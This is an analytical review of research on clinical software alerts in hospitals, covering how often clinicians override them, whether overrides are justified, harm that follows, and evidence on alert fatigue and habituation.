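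The most common alert reminded staff to verify the medicines a patient had been taking at home. It fired 303,166 times, and clinicians took no action in 99% of cases. Doctors and pharmacists share this task, and the alert fired if a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished. Nurses overrode an alert about suicidal thoughts 98% of the time. It relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's long-term problem list, even when the patient had come to hospital for something else. Both alerts covered important subjects but fired at the wrong time or for the wrong patient.

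Other alerts on the list were harder to remove. Clinicians overrode a discharge planning reminder 86% of the time, but the hospital kept it to meet a regulatory requirement. About half of the interruptions involved regulation or compliance.

*The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* reports a review of overridden alerts at a hospital in Jeddah. It estimates that a similar clean-up there, switching off four alerts and refining 14 others, would remove 32% of the clinically irrelevant alerts.

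A high override rate is a reason to review an alert, but not enough reason to remove it. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (2008), van der Sijs and colleagues asked doctors and hospital pharmacists whether their hospital could safely switch off 24 interaction alerts that doctors often overrode. The study found that switching them off for the whole hospital would be problematic. Doctors differed in how much they knew about the drugs, and departments differed in how routinely they monitored patients, so a warning that a kidney specialist doesn't need may still be useful to a surgeon.

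Some hospitals rarely act on override counts. According to *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, which is based on interviews with clinical leads and information systems staff, the information systems department considered an alert successful if it fired as designed and gave accurate information. This definition did not include acceptance rates or patient outcomes, and staff changed or retired few existing alerts.

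### Programmes that removed or redesigned alerts

Vanderbilt's programme, called Clickbusters, ran for two rounds of about three months each in 2020. The hospital had 419 alerts, which fired 488,425 times a week. Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff volunteered to review individual alerts. They looked at how often colleagues accepted each alert, what the medical evidence supported and what users had written when overriding it. Participants earned points, and the top scorers won a "golden mouse" trophy.

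The volunteers reviewed 84 alerts. The hospital switched off 10, modified 42 and left 32 unchanged. After allowing for unrelated changes, such as the pandemic's effect on visits, McCoy and colleagues estimated that this removed 71,227 firings a week, or about 15% of the total. One unnecessary alert about chronic care management accounted for 40,813 of them.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022) describes all 71,227 eliminated alerts as interruptive. That cannot be right, because clinicians were receiving only 42,982 interruptive alerts a week before the programme began. Many of the eliminated alerts must have been passive alerts, which take up less of clinicians' time.

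*Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems*, a review of attempts to improve prescribing software, describes a larger relative reduction at a children's hospital in Tennessee. The hospital suppressed some drug-interaction alerts and used patients' records to filter others, and the number of interruptive interaction alerts fell by 40%.

Hospitals can also change how an alert looks or who receives it. Hussain and colleagues compared designs using the 22 studies that had searched charts for later changes. On average, prescribers accepted 38.67% of the advice in interruptive pop-ups and 61.57% of the advice delivered in other ways. In four of the seven alternatives, the alert went to a pharmacist, who could contact the prescriber. The other three used faxes or letters, or let prescribers start the check themselves. Sorting pop-ups by risk or asking for a reason to override did not appear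 to raise acceptance.

The gap between pop-ups and the alternatives is large, but the studies covered different hospitals and different kinds of advice, so the alert design may not have caused all of it. Pharmacists may also have filtered out irrelevant alerts before contacting prescribers, who would then accept a higher share of the advice even if they gave each piece no more thought than they gave a pop-up.

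A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. In *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*, clinicians received either a commercial alert or a redesigned one, both recommending a beta-blocker (a type of heart drug). They dismissed the commercial alert outright about 70% of the time and the redesigned one 38% of the time. However, they prescribed the drug after only 15 of the 106 redesigned alerts and none of the 59 commercial ones. The redesign increased prescribing, but by much less than it reduced dismissals.

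### Why a lower override rate may not mean more attention

Like the acceptance rate in the earlier example, the override rate improves automatically when a hospital removes alerts that clinicians nearly always override. Suppose that 80 of 100 alerts are irrelevant and doctors override 95% of them, while the other 20 are relevant and doctors override 50%. The overall rate is:

(80 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.50) ÷ 100 = 86%

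The hospital then removes 60 of the irrelevant alerts:

(20 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.50) ÷ 40 = 72.5%

The override rate has fallen by 13.5 percentage points, but doctors treat each remaining alert as they did before and still override 10 of the 20 relevant ones. They do benefit from having 60 fewer interruptions.

The overall override rate can fall even as doctors become less attentive. If they start to override 60% of the relevant alerts after the removal, the overall rate is 77.5%, down from 86%.

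The same effect would occur at the Mayo Clinic. If 11 alerts with an override rate of 95% produce half of all overrides, and the rest have a rate of 75%, the overall rate is about 84%. Deleting the 11 would lower it to 75% even if clinicians responded to the others as before. At Vanderbilt, if clinicians had accepted none of the alerts that the programme removed, removing them would have raised the acceptance rate from 1.5% to about 1.8%. McCoy and colleagues did not report the acceptance rate after the programme.

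Among the 40 alerts the example hospital kept, the override rate is 72.5% both before and after the change, so the apparent improvement disappears. Even a real fall in that rate wouldn't show whether doctors had read the alerts more carefully or were right to accept more of them.

The calculation also applies to AI alerts. When a hospital raises the alert threshold of a sepsis model, it removes mostly false alerts, so the override rate is likely to fall even if nurses and doctors respond as before. It also removes some true alerts, and the override rate no longer includes the patients they concerned.

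## How often overrides are justified, and what harm follows

Researchers read patients' charts to judge whether each override was appropriate, meaning clinically right for that patient, because a count of overrides doesn't show this. In three of the main studies, reviewers judged 53%, about 60% and 82% of overrides appropriate. The rates differed much more between types of alert than between studies. All of these alerts were rule-based, and nearly all concerned drug orders. Patients were harmed more often after overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate, but in most cases the drug was only a possible cause.

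### How reviewers judge an override

Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used chart review in six intensive care units between July 2016 and April 2017. They worked in four steps:

1. They chose which overrides to review. The units' software had shown 24,231 alerts about allergies, drug interactions, doses, older patients and kidney function. The team picked kinds of alert that were common or concerned serious harm, which left 2,448 overrides.
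2. A group from several professions agreed on criteria for each type of alert. An override could count as appropriate if, for example, the patient had already taken the drug at home without problems.
3. Two pharmacists read the charts separately and classified every override.
4. The team measured how often the pharmacists agreed. The two then discussed their disagreements, and a doctor settled any that remained.

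The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reported kappas between 0.79 and 0.97. The Boston team reported a kappa of 0.89, with agreement on 92.1% of cases. That kappa looks high for this level of agreement, because a yes-or-no judgement with the same agreement would give about 0.74. A high kappa only means that the reviewers applied the criteria in the same way, and the criteria could still be wrong.

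Reviewers agree less when they have to rely more on their own judgement. At Vanderbilt University Hospital, kidney specialists reviewed alerts about drugs that can damage failing kidneys or build up in the body when the kidneys fail. They agreed on whether the alert was appropriate in 85% of cases, but they would have agreed in roughly 70% by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.46 for the alerts and 0.37 for their judgements of the doctors' responses. Some reviewers would have waited for another blood test where others would have acted at once. The charts did not always give the reason for a drug or the patient's past experience with it, so the reviewers had to make assumptions about things the treating doctor may have known.

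Reviewers can also be influenced by hindsight. They may see a decision to continue two interacting drugs as careless if the patient later collapsed, but as sensible if nothing happened. In Boston, the people who looked for harm did not know whether the override had been judged appropriate. This kept that judgement from biasing the harm figures, but it did not stop knowledge of the outcome from affecting how reviewers judged the override.

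### Results by type of alert

The 53% figure comes from outpatient practices, where clinicians overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts (52.6%) over three years. Reviewers examined 600 of those overrides. Karen Nanji led a similar study by much the same team at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019). About 60% of the overrides there were appropriate, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden*.

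The table gives the percentage of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate in these two studies and in two intensive care studies at Brigham and Women's. Most of the figures come from the systematic review, and the inpatient figures for kidney and age-related alerts come from Becker's.

| Alert type | Outpatients, 2009–11 | Inpatients, 2009–12 | Intensive care, 2009–11 | Intensive care, 2016–17 |
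|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 92% | 96.5% | 94% | 83.4% |
| Drug interaction | 12% | 62% | 84% | 82% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% | – | – |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2.2% | 27% | 87.5% |
| Patient's age | 39% | 26.4% | 57% | 14.3% |
| Dose | – | – | – | 43.9% |

Clinicians are usually right to override allergy alerts, partly because allergy records are imprecise. In the later intensive care study, doctors overrode 99 alerts about a definite match between paracetamol and a recorded allergy, but only 10 of those records were for paracetamol alone. The others were for products that combine it with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* uses records of drugs that patients have tolerated to find false allergy alerts.

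The share of kidney alert overrides in intensive care that were justified rose from 27% in one study to 87.5% in the other. Between the two studies, the hospital replaced its own software, which staff had refined over years, with a commercial system. About half of the overridden kidney alerts in the new system concerned electrolytes such as potassium, for which the old system had no active alerts. The researchers considered these alerts clinically insignificant. Doctors therefore had more alerts that they were right to override, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean they had become better at judging them.

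A low percentage can also be misleading. In the later study, only 14.3% of overrides of age-related alerts were appropriate, but doctors overrode just 2.3% of those alerts. The sample contained 21 such overrides, compared with 1,806 overrides of drug-interaction alerts.

The result can also depend on which overrides reviewers examine and what criteria they use. In the outpatient study, reviewers judged only 12% of interaction overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which covers primary care over the same three years and shares several authors, reports 68.2%. Its reviewers took eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. That sample might be expected to give a lower rate than average, so the studies probably differed in their criteria or in the alerts they covered. Park and colleagues sampled often-overridden alerts because they expected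 them to be less relevant, and found that only 7.3% were clinically relevant.

### Judging the alert and the response separately

Reviews that cover only overrides miss cases in which a clinician follows a bad alert. In *A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts* (2012), McCoy, Waitman and colleagues proposed judging the alert and the response separately, which gives four possible outcomes. They tested the framework on alerts about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

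The Vanderbilt reviewers also judged both. The Vanderbilt alert fired when a patient on certain drugs had a sharp rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The table shows how the 487 cases divide by outcome, with an invented example of each.

| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| **Appropriate alert** | Success (317): the kidneys are failing and the doctor lowers the dose | Non-adherence (74): the kidneys are failing and the doctor leaves a dangerous dose unchanged |
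| **Inappropriate alert** | Justifiable override (88): the creatinine result was a laboratory error and the doctor leaves the dose unchanged | Unintended adverse consequence (8): the result was an error and the doctor stops a necessary antibiotic |

Doctors at first deferred 67% of these alerts, but they responded inappropriately to an appropriate alert in only 15% of cases. They often changed or stopped the drug later, although some of those drugs might have been due to stop anyway.

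The two judgements also help show whether doctors distinguish good alerts from bad ones. If 82% of alerts deserve to be overridden, a doctor who dismisses every alert unread will have an appropriate override rate of 82%, so a high rate is not evidence of careful reading. Doctors who take in the information should override bad alerts more often than good ones. At Vanderbilt, doctors initially deferred 75% of the inappropriate alerts and 65% of the appropriate ones. For their final responses, the figures were 48% and 34%. The difference suggests that they distinguished somewhat between the two, but they could have known about the patient's kidneys without reading the alert.

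AI alerts would be harder to judge this way. Reviewers can look up whether creatinine rose, but a patient who never developed sepsis may still have been worth examining. Alerts from a language model would also not use standard messages, so reviewers couldn't agree on criteria for each message in advance.

### Why "will monitor" is weak evidence

The systematic review found that "will monitor" was one of the most common reasons for overriding an alert. In the later intensive care study, the software required a reason only for allergy alerts. Doctors gave one for 28% of the interaction alerts they overrode, and 68% of those reasons were "will monitor". Doctors who chose it may have planned to monitor the patient, or may have picked it just to close the alert window.

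A doctor who overrides an alert and means to monitor the patient may still forget. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2019), Wright, McEvoy and colleagues point out that many override reasons commit the clinician to doing something in a separate step after the alert has closed. With other reasons, the clinician leaves the matter to a colleague, who often cannot see the reason given.

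Such promises can account for most overrides. In Samal and colleagues' study of blood pressure alerts, doctors justified 88% of overrides by saying they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Software could help doctors keep these promises by linking them to orders. For example, if a doctor chose "will monitor" for an interaction involving the heart drug digoxin, the system could order a test of the patient's blood digoxin level.

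Some override reasons are more informative, but they can still be wrong. In one intensive care study in the systematic review, reviewers assessed overrides for which the doctor had chosen "inaccurate warning" as the reason. They judged about 83% of these overrides appropriate for allergy alerts and 85% for dose alerts, but none for interaction alerts. In another case, a doctor overrode an allergy alert for the antibiotic vancomycin, saying the patient had tolerated it before, and the patient developed a patchy rash.

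Even when clinicians are required to give a reason for an override, the reason may not be useful. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) found that clinicians at hospitals in Saudi Arabia gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides. Of the reasons they typed themselves, 68% were meaningless strings of characters.

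### How complaints exposed broken alerts

Typed comments can also reveal faults in the alerts. A student researcher reviewing overrides at Partners HealthCare in Boston noticed that some clinicians sounded angry in their comments. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then examined 120 alert rules that had each received at least ten comments, in *Cranky comments* (2019). They read up to 50 comments per rule and compared the complaints with the patients' records and the rule's logic.

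They classified 62 of the rules as broken and another 13 as needing improvement. One rule was supposed to warn about low or missing potassium results in patients on digoxin, but it also fired when the laboratory had entered text instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a blood sample with damaged cells. Fixing this cut alerts from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule recommended a beta-blocker to patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug database listed carvedilol in a separate class. One clinician commented, "you are stupid". A third rule prompted clinicians to order blood tests for cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, in patients who were using it only as eye drops.

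The 75 faulty rules made up 27% of the 282 rules that fired during the study. The true share could be higher, because the team did not examine rules with fewer than ten comments. But the team counted a rule as broken if it fired even once against its stated logic, so some of the 62 rules counted as broken may have worked correctly most of the time.

Ranking rules by the proportion of their alerts that drew a comment did not help find the faulty ones. Only eight of the top 20 were faulty, fewer than in a random selection. Ranking rules by the share of comments with words or punctuation that expressed irritation worked better, with 16 faulty rules in the top 20. A trained text classifier found 17 but took much more work to set up. Partners now sends all new comments to its alert team every day, with those that express irritation highlighted.

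These comments are some of the best evidence in the log that a clinician read an alert. Someone who types "NOT ON CYCLOSPORINE" has understood the message and checked it against what they know about the patient.

Comments reveal only the faults that annoy someone enough to write about them. Al Wahsh and colleagues found other faults at the Mayo Clinic by screening for alerts with many overrides. For example, one alert meant for the emergency department fired by accident when outpatient staff opened a patient's record. Neither method is likely to find an alert that should fire but doesn't.

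### Harm after overrides

In the later Boston intensive care study, patients received the drug in question after 1,636 of the 2,448 overrides. Reviewers found 56 adverse drug events (injuries from a drug), with 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. These rates match the simple averages of the rates for the five alert types, which give the 21 age-related overrides as much weight as the 1,806 interaction overrides. For interaction alerts alone, there were 11.4 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.0 per 100 appropriate ones.

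After adjusting for age, sex and severity of illness, the researchers found that the odds of an adverse event were 6.14 times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one (95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71). According to the systematic review, four other studies also found more harm after inappropriate overrides. One of them, which covered only dose alerts, found 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones.

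The association is fairly consistent, but it does not prove that the overrides caused the harm. Only four of the 56 events in the intensive care study were definitely due to the drug. The other 52 could have had another cause. For example, the illness itself can cause confusion.

At least 36 of the events were changes in the heart's electrical activity. The researchers counted an adverse event if the QTc interval, a measurement from a heart tracing, exceeded 500 milliseconds. An interval that long raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm but is not itself a symptom. The researchers also used the QTc interval measured before treatment to judge whether an override was appropriate. Patients whose interval was already long were therefore more likely to have an override judged inappropriate, and more likely to pass 500 milliseconds whatever the doctor did. The researchers did not include this earlier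 measurement in their adjustment.

In the one life-threatening event, a doctor overrode an alert about giving trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, to a patient who was taking the HIV drug ritonavir. The patient was also receiving quetiapine for agitation. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The alert concerned a real danger, and the drugs may have contributed to the death. But the patient was already at high risk before receiving the new drugs, with a QTc interval of 535 milliseconds on admission.

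More generally, sicker patients take more drugs, trigger more alerts and suffer more harm from other causes. The researchers adjusted for an organ failure score, but they measured it at the patient's first override in the study, and a patient's condition in intensive care can change quickly. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with 2.25 more days in intensive care. Harm from the drugs could explain this, but a long stay also allows more time for overrides and complications.

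### The estimate of 196,600 adverse drug events

As Wang and colleagues summarise it, *The national cost of adverse drug events* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2018) estimated that US clinicians dismissed about 57.6 million alerts about possible adverse drug events in 2014. About 5.5 million of those overrides were estimated to be inappropriate, and about 196,600 adverse drug events to have followed. The estimate of adverse events comes from statistical models that used figures from the medical literature and a sample of 40,990 inpatients at Brigham and Women's, not from a national count.

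The published totals imply that 9.5% of overrides were inappropriate and that 3.6% of those led to an adverse event:

57.6 million × 0.095 × 0.036 ≈ 197,000

Both percentages are low compared with those in the chart reviews. Nanji's team judged about 40% of inpatient overrides inappropriate. With that share and the same rate of harm, the total would be about 820,000. If the share stayed at 9.5% but harm was as common as it was after inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts in intensive care, the total would be about 630,000. Neither is a better estimate, because the studies covered different alerts and intensive care patients are unusually vulnerable, but they show how much the total depends on the inputs.

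Some of the events would have happened even if clinicians had followed every alert. In the intensive care study, adverse events followed 2 in every 100 interaction-alert overrides that reviewers considered appropriate. To estimate how many injuries better responses could prevent, researchers would need to compare similar patients whose clinicians did and did not receive the alert.

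## How responses change as the same alert is repeated

To show that clinicians stop responding to an alert because they have seen it too often, researchers need to follow the same clinicians over time. Four studies, all of rule-based alerts, come close to doing so, and their results differ. Doctors' response to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell over 36 weeks. Response to a depression alert held steady for more than a year, then fell after doctors began to receive more alerts of other kinds. Response to newly launched reminders in primary care showed no general decline. Doctors in Singapore dismissed a catheter alert faster as they saw more of it.

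### Extra reminders and repeats in primary care

Ancker and colleagues tried to separate overload from desensitisation, using records from a network of safety-net clinics in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, 112 primary care clinicians there received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines, cancer screening and diabetes tests. They also received 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

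The team counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. For the median clinician, 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats.

Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. These differences are relative, so if clinicians who get three reminders per visit accept 20% of them, similar clinicians who get four would accept 14%, and those who get five about 10%. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference to acceptance, so the pattern does not simply reflect who was busiest.

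These figures compare different clinicians, so they do not show that a given clinician would accept 30% fewer reminders if the software added one to each visit. Clinicians who receive many reminders tend to have sicker patients, and the team could adjust for this only roughly, using the average number of conditions among each clinician's patients. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, the opposite of what overload would be expected to cause. The team suspected that these clinicians differed in some unmeasured way, such as having more patients who take many drugs. A similar difference could account for some of the 30%.

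Another problem with the finding about repeats is that low acceptance can cause them. If an overridden reminder comes back at the next visit, a clinician who accepts few reminders will see more repeats. Repeats are also likely to involve patients for whom the clinician had a reason to override the reminder. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode later repeats for the same patient 87.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted the first one. Habit could explain this difference, but so could a lasting reason, such as a patient who refused a vaccine in October and still doesn't want it in December.

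To test for desensitisation, the team plotted 46 clinicians' monthly acceptance rates for six reminders that the clinics launched during the study. If clinicians grew used to a reminder, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65 followed this pattern, and the team thought its acceptance fell because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and the remaining three had no clear trend.

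This is evidence against the simplest version of the repetition claim, that an alert works best when it is new and steadily loses its effect, but it is weaker evidence against habituation in general. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, and the team acknowledged that such heavy exposure could have hidden an effect. Habituation can spread to similar stimuli, so clinicians may already have been paying little attention to reminders when the new ones appeared. The study also covered only six reminders, so it could have missed a modest decline. Drug alerts could not have provided a better test, because doctors accepted only 0.2% of them and nurse practitioners 0.9%, so acceptance could hardly have fallen further.

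Ancker and colleagues cite two other findings that support overload as an explanation. In a chart review of alerts about the blood thinner warfarin, the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. In a trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, each additional message per week was associated with 41% lower odds of recalling what a message said. Recall is a better indication than a click that someone read a message, but these messages did not interrupt anyone in the middle of an order.

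### Declines over months

Unlike Ancker and colleagues, Embi and Leonard (2012) found in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* that doctors responded less over time. They tracked 178 doctors' responses for 36 weeks to alerts about patients who might be eligible for a clinical trial. The response rate started at about 50%, fell by 2.7% every two weeks, and was still about 35% at the end.

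The 2.7% is also a relative decline. Eighteen such declines would take the response rate from 50% to about 31% (0.5 × 0.973¹⁸), close to the observed rate. Ancker and colleagues describe the decline as 2.7% per week, but a weekly decline of that size would have left a response rate of only about 19%.

Doctors in this study saw few repeats. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* reports a total of 907 alerts, which works out at about five per doctor, or one every seven weeks. Habituation is usually weaker when a stimulus is rare, so it probably does not explain the whole decline. Doctors may also have lost interest in the trial, or already referred the patients they thought suitable. The random assignment of doctors to receive alerts does not help explain why responses changed over time within that group.

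The rate of referrals to the trial fell from about 33% to 9%, much faster than the response rate, according to Health Data Management's *Study*, a news report on the research. If both rates are percentages of the same alerts, about two in three responses led to a referral at the start and only one in four at the end. Some doctors may have clicked just to close the alert, and others may have checked the patient and found no reason to refer.

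A much larger study, *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022), followed a single passive alert for 41 months. It used records of 55,649 visits to 418 doctors at UCLA Health in Los Angeles. The alert appeared when a patient's answers to a standard questionnaire suggested at least mild depression. Doctors counted as responding if they added a diagnosis, opened further guidance, or confirmed a next step such as treatment or a referral.

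From September 2017 to January 2019, doctors' response to the depression alert was steady, at 50–60% of visits each month. In June 2019, the average number of other alerts in the same visits doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2. Response to the depression alert then declined gradually over many months. The decline began before a major software upgrade in November 2019 and before the pandemic, so neither can have started it.

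The researchers counted how many alerts of any kind, apart from drug alerts, each doctor had received in the 90 days before a visit. The response rates below are adjusted for differences between doctors and between patients.

| Alerts received in the previous 90 days | Response to the depression alert |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39.3% |
| 125–333 | 42.0% |
| 334–720 | 31.5% |
| More than 720 | 19.8% |

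The number of other alerts in the same visit mattered less. Doctors responded in 35.2% of visits with no other alerts and 29.7% of visits with three or more. In an analysis of both counts together, other alerts in the same visit reduced responses only among doctors with a moderate number of recent alerts.

Overload alone does not explain this well, because its effect should depend mainly on what the doctor is dealing with at the time. Doctors' experience in earlier visits also seems to have affected their response. They may have become habituated to alerts in general, or learned that most were not worth opening. Repetition of the depression alert is a less likely cause, because the typical doctor saw it 72 times during the study, fewer than twice a month, and response held steady until the other alerts multiplied.

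Murad and colleagues repeated the UCLA analysis comparing each doctor only with themselves and found much the same result, so fixed differences between attentive and inattentive doctors do not explain it. But their model did not adjust for the date. Alerts became more common over the same period in which response fell, so any other gradual change at UCLA could look like an effect of the alerts. The 90-day alert count also rises when a doctor sees more patients, so it does not separate exposure to alerts from workload.

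Doctors may also have dealt with the depression without touching the alert, which the study would have counted as no response. Psychiatrists responded to the alert in only 7.8% of visits, compared with 35.2% for internal medicine specialists, and they are unlikely to have cared less about depression.

Some evidence suggests that doctors who responded took in what the alert said. The patient's depression score appeared at the top of the alert, and each additional point raised the odds of a response by about 5%, so a patient with a score of 20 would have about 60% higher odds of getting a response than a similar patient with a score of 10. Doctors could have judged the severity from talking to the patient rather than from the score, but either way they did not treat every alert the same.

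Responses to some reminders do not seem to decline at all. *Clinical Reminders Designed and Implemented Using Cognitive and Organizational Science Principles* (Green, Nease and colleagues, 2009) reported that reminders built on those principles did not produce "reminder fatigue". Synapse Medicine, a company that sells drug-interaction alerts, describes a study of family practices where the software timed reminders to appointments and clinicians chose when to deal with them. Response did not fall over time or as the number of reminders in a visit rose. The design may have prevented fatigue, but responses to the New York reminders did not generally decline either, even though those reminders usually appeared as soon as the clinician opened the chart. Researchers would need to compare the two designs in the same clinics to find out whether the design made the difference.

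### The habit score and what can imitate it

Wang and colleagues could follow an alert from the day it was introduced, which was an unusual advantage. A hospital campus in Singapore built the alert in March 2017 to reduce infections from urinary catheters, and made it look different from the system's other alerts. It appeared when a doctor opened the record of a patient who had had a catheter for a long time. The doctor could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the alert. A dismissed alert came back the next time the doctor opened the record, but one the doctor had acted on did not.

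By December 2018, 1,152 doctors had received 66,049 of these alerts for 1,874 patients and dismissed 91.2% of them. The researchers used their running-average formula to give each doctor a habit score, with α setting how far each response moves it.

With α at 0.1, the first dismissal moves the score from 0 to 0.1. The second adds a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, which gives 0.19, and the third gives 0.271. After *n* dismissals in a row, the score is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

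The researchers did not know how fast such a habit forms, so they tried three values of α. The choice makes a large difference to the score:

| α | After 10 dismissals | After 10 dismissals and one acknowledgement | After 60 dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

Doctors with higher scores were more likely to dismiss the next alert with all three values. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissal and 36% to 51% higher odds of dismissal in under a second. The pattern held for doctors of every rank, from interns to senior specialists.

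Only past dismissals raise the score, so the finding means that doctors who have recently dismissed the alert tend to dismiss it again. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the score with each doctor's past dismissal rate. Habit would produce this pattern, but so would any stable reason for dismissing the alert.

Suppose two doctors judge each alert on its merits and have no habit. One is a consultant who rarely manages catheters and dismisses 95% of the alerts, while the other manages them daily and dismisses 50%. Over time their scores will settle around 0.95 and 0.50, and the doctor with the higher score will dismiss more of the next alerts. In the Singapore data, differences between doctors accounted for about 72% of the variation in dismissals that the other factors in the model did not explain.

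In their main analysis, Wang and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each doctor only with themselves. This removes lasting differences between doctors, but not differences between their patients. A doctor might dismiss every alert for a patient whose catheter is another team's responsibility, and promptly answer those for their own patients. Because the alerts come in runs as the doctor reopens the same record, the score climbs during a run of dismissals, and the next alert in the run is likely to be dismissed too. The researchers adjusted for the patient's age, length of stay and number of diagnoses, but not for whether the patient needed the catheter or who was responsible for it. They say the study cannot establish that habit caused the dismissals.

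A stronger test would change the alert in a way unrelated to the patient. The hospital could move the dismiss button for a randomly chosen half of its doctors. Doctors who had been dismissing the alert out of habit should then dismiss it less often at first, while those with a clinical reason should find the new button and keep dismissing it.

### What faster responses mean

In the Singapore study, doctors dismissed 13.2% of all alerts in under one second and 72.5% in under three. The average response time fell from 5.90 seconds at a doctor's first alert to 2.43 seconds at the 60th.

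The alert's main message was an 18-word statement about how many hospital infections come from catheters. It takes four or five seconds to read at a typical speed of about four words a second. On average, doctors had time to read it at their first alert but not at their 60th. By then they had no need to, since the message was the same for every patient. It also didn't include the information a doctor needed to decide whether a particular patient still needed a catheter. Someone who had just examined the patient could make that decision before the alert appeared.

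A doctor who dismisses an alert in under a second is less likely to have thought about it, although one who reopens the same record three times in an hour may have done so already. Response times would be more informative if researchers also knew which catheters should have been removed. They could then check, as the Vanderbilt reviewers did for kidney alerts, whether doctors were less likely to dismiss correct alerts.

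The fall from 5.90 to 2.43 seconds may also overstate how much individual doctors sped up. All 1,152 doctors contributed to the first figure, but only those who received at least 60 alerts contributed to the second, and the average doctor received about 57. Doctors who open many records may be quicker with every alert. A separate analysis is consistent with this. When the researchers pooled all doctors, a rise in the habit score from 0 to 1 was associated with responses about 2.4 seconds faster. When they compared each doctor only with themselves, the difference shrank to about 1.2 seconds and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

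Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Baysari and others in which senior doctors read only 17% of the alerts they received, while junior doctors read 78%. In Singapore, senior and junior doctors had similar response times. The hospitals and alerts were different, but the contrast is a reason not to treat response time as a measure of reading.

### How repeat firing inflates the override rate

An alert that repeats until someone acts on it will have a high override rate even if someone always eventually does. Suppose that a doctor opens a patient's record ten times, dismisses the catheter alert nine times while checking other things, and then orders the catheter's removal. The override rate is 90%, although the doctor did what the alert advised. If another doctor sees the alert once for each of ten patients and dismisses it for nine of them, the override rate is also 90%, but the doctor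 hasn't acted on the alert for those nine patients.

If a doctor acts on the *k*th showing and the alert then stops, the override rate for that patient is (*k* − 1) ÷ *k*. It is 50% if the doctor acts on the second showing, 80% on the fifth and 95% on the twentieth.

The 91.2% dismissal rate from Singapore doesn't show how many catheters doctors eventually dealt with, because each patient triggered about 35 alerts on average. Doctors responded with something other than a dismissal 5,813 times, or about three times per patient. They may have eventually dealt with every catheter, or dealt with some repeatedly and ignored the rest.

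Response to a repeated alert can appear to fall sharply when clicks are counted per firing, even if clicks per patient stay the same. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* compares an alert during the 19 weeks before a redesign and the 19 weeks after it. The alert went from firing 1.12 times per patient to 4.92 times, but users clicked its link 0.67 times per patient in both periods. Clicks per firing therefore fell from about 60% to 14%.

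Counting by patient, however, hides delays and interruptions. If the nine dismissals in the first example took place over three days, the patient had a catheter for three days longer than necessary. The alert also interrupted the doctor each time it appeared. Murad and colleagues counted one response or non-response per visit, a compromise that suits an outpatient clinic better than a hospital ward, where doctors open the same record many times a day.

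### Long-term evidence on AI alerts

Clinicians may have good reason to respond less, so a falling response rate is not necessarily a sign of fatigue. Ray and colleagues examined 22 reviews and found a stated measure of alert fatigue in only one, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. They propose identifying fatigue by a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. None of the four studies meets that standard, because none assessed whether individual responses were appropriate. The UCLA study comes closest because it had a long steady period before the decline.

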